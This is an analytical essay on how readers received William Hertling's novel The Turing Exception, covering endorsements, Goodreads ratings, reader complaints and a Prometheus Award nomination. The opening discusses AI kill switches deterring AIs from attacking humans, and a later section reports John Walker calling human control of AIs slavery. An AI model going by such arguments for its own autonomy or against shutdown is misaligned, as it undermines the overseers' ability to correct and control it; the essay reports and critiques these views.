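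He worried most about speed and scale. A bad human doctor might harm a few dozen patients, he wrote, while a medical AI installed in every hospital could harm hundreds of thousands. He concluded that "we probably don't want to stop work on AI", but that far too little research was going into making it safer. He was glad that someone as famous as Musk was drawing attention to that shortfall.

When Danaylov interviewed Hertling shortly after the novel came out, they discussed a kill switch for the internet as one way to reduce the danger. Salib and Goldstein's model gives a reason to build a similar switch for AIs, even if it wouldn't always work, because the risk of being shut down would make attacking humans less attractive. But a switch can't deter AIs that don't know it exists, so the hidden shutdown command that Jon Spriggs describes in the novel wouldn't discourage an attack.

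## How technologists and other readers received the book

Most of the technologists who praised *The Turing Exception* had some connection to Hertling. They were reading a friend's draft or a free copy, or providing a publicity quote, though their praise may still be sincere.

Brad Feld, a managing director of the venture capital firm Foundry Group, had the closest ties to Hertling. He calls Hertling a friend and publishes Hertling's guest posts on his blog. Hertling had already named a minor character in *The Last Firewall* after him. Feld wrote about *The Turing Exception*, the fourth novel in the series, in December 2014, the day after he finished an uncopyedited draft. He ranked Hertling among his five favourite contemporary science fiction writers. He loved the character Cat, enjoyed the jokes hidden in the text, and called the politics a "delicious caricature" of the world at the time.

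Feld grew more anxious as he read the book, partly because of how quickly AIs could advance, which had also struck him when he compared the novel with Asimov's. In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, AIs have spread across the galaxy by the 2800s, and Feld expected Hertling's AIs to get that far sooner. He was also uneasy about prediction itself. Much of what Asimov imagined in 1950 turned out wrong, and Feld thought nobody would know how well Hertling had done until 2045.

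Feld's unease stayed with him. Some years later, he was inspired by a video, watched by millions, of a bear cub struggling up a snowy cliff, until he read that the drone filming it had probably terrified the bears. It reminded him of the drone swarms in Hertling's and Daniel Suarez's novels. He decided that disaster was more likely to come from people failing to foresee the consequences of what they build than from a killer AI.

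The novel's publicity, reproduced by the book database FictionDB, includes a line calling Hertling "the Asimov of our generation", which praises the author but doesn't describe this book. Harper Reed, chief technology officer of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, wrote that the novel captures both good and frightening ideas about the singularity and leaves room for hope. Ben Huh, chief executive of the humour-website company Cheezburger, called it action-packed but nuanced. The three men quoted had also endorsed Hertling's *The Last Firewall*. Hertling published the book himself, so he presumably chose the quotations, and a single sentence chosen for publicity is weak evidence of what Reed or Huh thought of the whole novel.

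Nikola Danaylov, who hosts a podcast about the singularity, found the scenarios in Hertling's series "emotionally engaging and logically compelling". He had read all four books when he posted a 70-minute interview with Hertling on 16 March 2015, eleven days after the novel came out. They had already recorded an interview and a panel discussion at the house of the science fiction writer Greg Bear. In the new interview, they discussed whether AI or humanity itself is the greater danger to human survival, and what happens when many people can afford the hardware to run a powerful AI. They also talked about how James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a book about the risk of losing control of AI, had affected Hertling.

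### John Walker and "Safetyland"

John Walker, a co-founder of Autodesk, the company behind the design program AutoCAD, received an advance copy from Hertling. He didn't review the book until September 2018, and he apologised for the delay. The free copy probably had little effect on his opinion, since the launch was long over and he had already reviewed the first three novels warmly. He calls the book a "thoroughly satisfying conclusion". He admires the speed of events, as he did in *A.I. Apocalypse*, because he thinks many stories about the singularity miss how fast everything would happen.

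Walker's Fourmilab review is also an attack on safety regulation. He attributes the American ban to "customary irrational fear" and responds to the economic ruin that follows with "there is no greater god in Safetyland". When the uploads lose their computers, he mourns the brilliant thinkers among them and sarcastically offers "but Safety" as the excuse.

In his 2016 Fourmilab review of *The Last Firewall*, Walker accepted Barrat's argument that failing to keep a superior machine intelligence in line with human values could end humanity. He also quoted Yudkowsky's remark that an AI may neither love nor hate you but can use your atoms for something else. The usual answer is to keep such machines under human control, but Walker called it slavery to keep intelligent beings subordinate and forbid them to act in their own interest. He ended the review by wondering what people will say when an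 AI asks them, "By what right?"

He never explains how humans could give up control and still be safe, and this gap affects his reading of the fourth novel. He says humanity "narrowly escaped extinction" in the third book, then calls the American reaction irrational. He counts the people who die because of the ban but doesn't mention the deaths in Miami, joking instead about South Florida and dodgy computing. He also puts the ban before Miami, which makes the government look even more foolish.

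Some of what Walker describes is in the book, though. Josh, a Goodreads reviewer, also read the novel as a story about politicians using fear of terror "to justify almost anything", and found that believable. Vicky, who was less interested in the politics, expected to root for the humans but by the end couldn't decide which side deserved to win.

### What the ratings show

In February 2026, Hertling's fourth novel had 1,955 ratings on Goodreads, 79% of them four or five stars. The mean works out at about 4.1 out of 5, the highest in the series, going by the Goodreads pages for *Avogadro Corp*, *A.I. Apocalypse* and *The Last Firewall*.

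| Novel | Ratings | Mean | Four or five stars | One or two stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Avogadro Corp* | 6,330 | 3.83 | 67% | 9% |
| *A.I. Apocalypse* | 4,003 | 4.05 | 76% | 5% |
| *The Last Firewall* | 3,622 | 4.00 | 74% | 6% |
| *The Turing Exception* | 1,955 | 4.13 | 79% | 4% |

The ratings are weak evidence that Hertling's books got better, because fewer than a third as many people rated the fourth book as the first, and those who disliked the early books had little reason to continue. A reader called Saphana gave up after *The Last Firewall*, writing "I've had enough. Skipping the last," so Saphana's opinion lowers the third book's average but doesn't affect the fourth's.

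This effect is large enough to explain the whole rise. The 4,228 people who gave *Avogadro Corp* four or five stars rated it 4.41 on average. If those readers alone had continued, and had liked every later book as much as the first, the fourth would have scored 4.41, higher than its real score. But some people do finish a series they no longer enjoy. Viktor Malieichyk says he listened to the last book only to get to the end.

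Goodreads displays thirty of its 96 written reviews of *The Turing Exception* on the book's main page. At least seven of these rank it below one or more of the earlier novels in the series, and only two clearly rank it above them. One of the two reviewers, Jon Spriggs, read it in less than a day and thought it was probably the best so far. The Cult of Me, writing on a separate blog, agreed. Thirty reviews are a small sample, but they suggest that the fourth book pleased most readers who had stayed with the series, though it was not their favourite.

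In his launch announcement, Hertling also asked readers for reviews, saying that even a star rating and a sentence or two on Amazon would have a huge impact. Many authors without a publisher do this, and fans tend to respond first. James Anderson, who praised the book on Goodreads a month after it came out, was surprised to find his name in the closing notes, where Hertling thanks people who supported him financially through Patreon.

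### What readers complained about

Readers disagreed most about the characters. Angie Boyter thought they lacked personality except when facing ethical choices, and Vicky wanted to know more about the feelings of everyone but Leon. But The Cult of Me thought the individuals, both human and AI, carried the story, and Mitchell Friedman found that it stayed personal even while the world was being destroyed. Vicky had read the earlier books too and loved the series, so having read them doesn't explain the disagreement.

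Vicky also disliked the "techno-babble", and compared the virtual reality scenes to an LSD trip. Another Goodreads reader still prefers *Avogadro Corp* because its central idea, a program that rewrites email, is easy to understand. It's harder to picture what a mind made of computronium would do. But Olof asked for more thrillers with the same level of technology, and The Cult of Me would happily have read more detail. Tomj found the pace too fast at first but came to enjoy it, and likened the style to Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix*, a 1985 novel full of invented technology.

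One reader found the first half repetitive because Hertling retells parts of the earlier books and sometimes of this one. Feld, who read a draft, had the different impression that Hertling hardly stops for background. The recaps may be meant for newcomers, since Spriggs says the afterword suggests that people can read the series in any order, but they don't seem to help enough. Michelle Bibliovino started with the fourth book by mistake, realised about a quarter of the way through, and went back to the beginning.

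Olof's complaint about the sketchy war is partly about scale, which some readers liked. One Goodreads reader thought Hertling had to hold back in the earlier novels because the world had to survive for the next book, but could go as far as he wanted in the last one. Gregg Kellogg thought the last book went too far, turning from speculation into "apocalypse fantasy".

Readers disagreed about the ending. One who had given the other three books five stars each gave this one fewer because of it, and Jaroslav Urban also disliked it. JoCo called it beautiful, and a reader named Ralph found it hopeful and a natural result of what came before. Vicky hadn't expected it, and recommends putting up with the jargon to reach it. Readers' opinions of the ending seem to depend on whether they can accept what happens to humanity, since hardly anyone says that it doesn't follow from the plot.

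The harshest review, titled "Unoriginal", is of the audiobook on Audible. The listener heard nothing in it beyond the predictions about AI and nanotech found in *Nature* or TED talks, and suspected Hertling of hoping for a film deal. Most of the technology was familiar in science fiction by 2015. Stross had used uploads and computronium ten years earlier in *Accelerando*. But a world that depends on AI, in which two large countries try to give it up and the others don't, is a less common idea, and Josh singles it out for praise. Another Audible listener thought the book raised good moral questions. Ralph says he still thinks of the series when he considers real drones and implants.

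### The Prometheus Award nomination

*The Turing Exception* received one literary prize nomination, for the Prometheus Award for Best Novel, which goes to science fiction and fantasy about liberty and the abuse of power. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Prometheus Award Finalists Chosen for Best Novel* (2016) lists it among fourteen nominees for the best novel of 2015, but not among the five finalists. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later argued for a worldwide halt to superintelligence, was also nominated but did not become a finalist.

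Michael Grossberg, who founded the society that gives the Prometheus Awards, explains in *What a nomination means (and doesn’t mean) in the Prometheus Awards* that a nomination shows only that at least one member admired the book enough to put it forward. A committee then reads and compares the nominees and picks the finalists, which is the first time the society itself approves of a book. The members vote on the winner, and in 2016 they chose Neal Stephenson's *Seveneves*, according to Locus' *2016 Prometheus Award Winners* (2016).

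A novel has to contain libertarian or anti-authoritarian themes to be eligible, so somebody in the society presumably read the book much as Walker did. The committee had no objection to the subject, since one of its finalists was Ramez Naam's *Apex*, which the society describes as being about whether governments should contain technology to protect people or allow it to advance despite big risks. Hertling's novel deals with a very similar question. Ralph read the two series at about the same time and preferred Hertling's, but the judges evidently didn't.

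Like *The Turing Exception*, Hertling's next novel, *Kill Process*, was nominated for the Prometheus Award but did not become a finalist. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Prometheus Award Finalists Chosen for Best Novel* (2017) lists it among the other nominees.

### Little sign of influence

Danaylov's introduction describes all four Singularity novels as "award-winning", but the honours he lists belong to the earlier ones. *Avogadro Corp* won a science fiction book of the year award from *Foreword Reviews*, a magazine that covers independent publishers, and *A.I. Apocalypse* was nominated for a Prometheus Award.

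Reviewers outside the circle of fans also chose to review the first book, *Avogadro Corp*. Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*, assessed it for the Cybersecurity Canon, a review series on the website of the security company Palo Alto Networks, four years after *The Turing Exception* came out. The blogger Mal Warwick, who covered the series, called Hertling "little-known" and found the third novel a disappointment.

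Web searches turn up no professional review of *The Turing Exception*, no mention of it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and no sign that AI researchers took it up in 2025 or 2026, when outlawing advanced AI had become a serious proposal. Academic journals and newspaper archives may contain something that a web search misses. The book was self-published, which made it hard to discover and left Hertling without a publisher to send it to critics. As the fourth volume of a series, it is also a hard place for new readers to start. As far as anyone can trace, it has influenced only people who had already read the other three.
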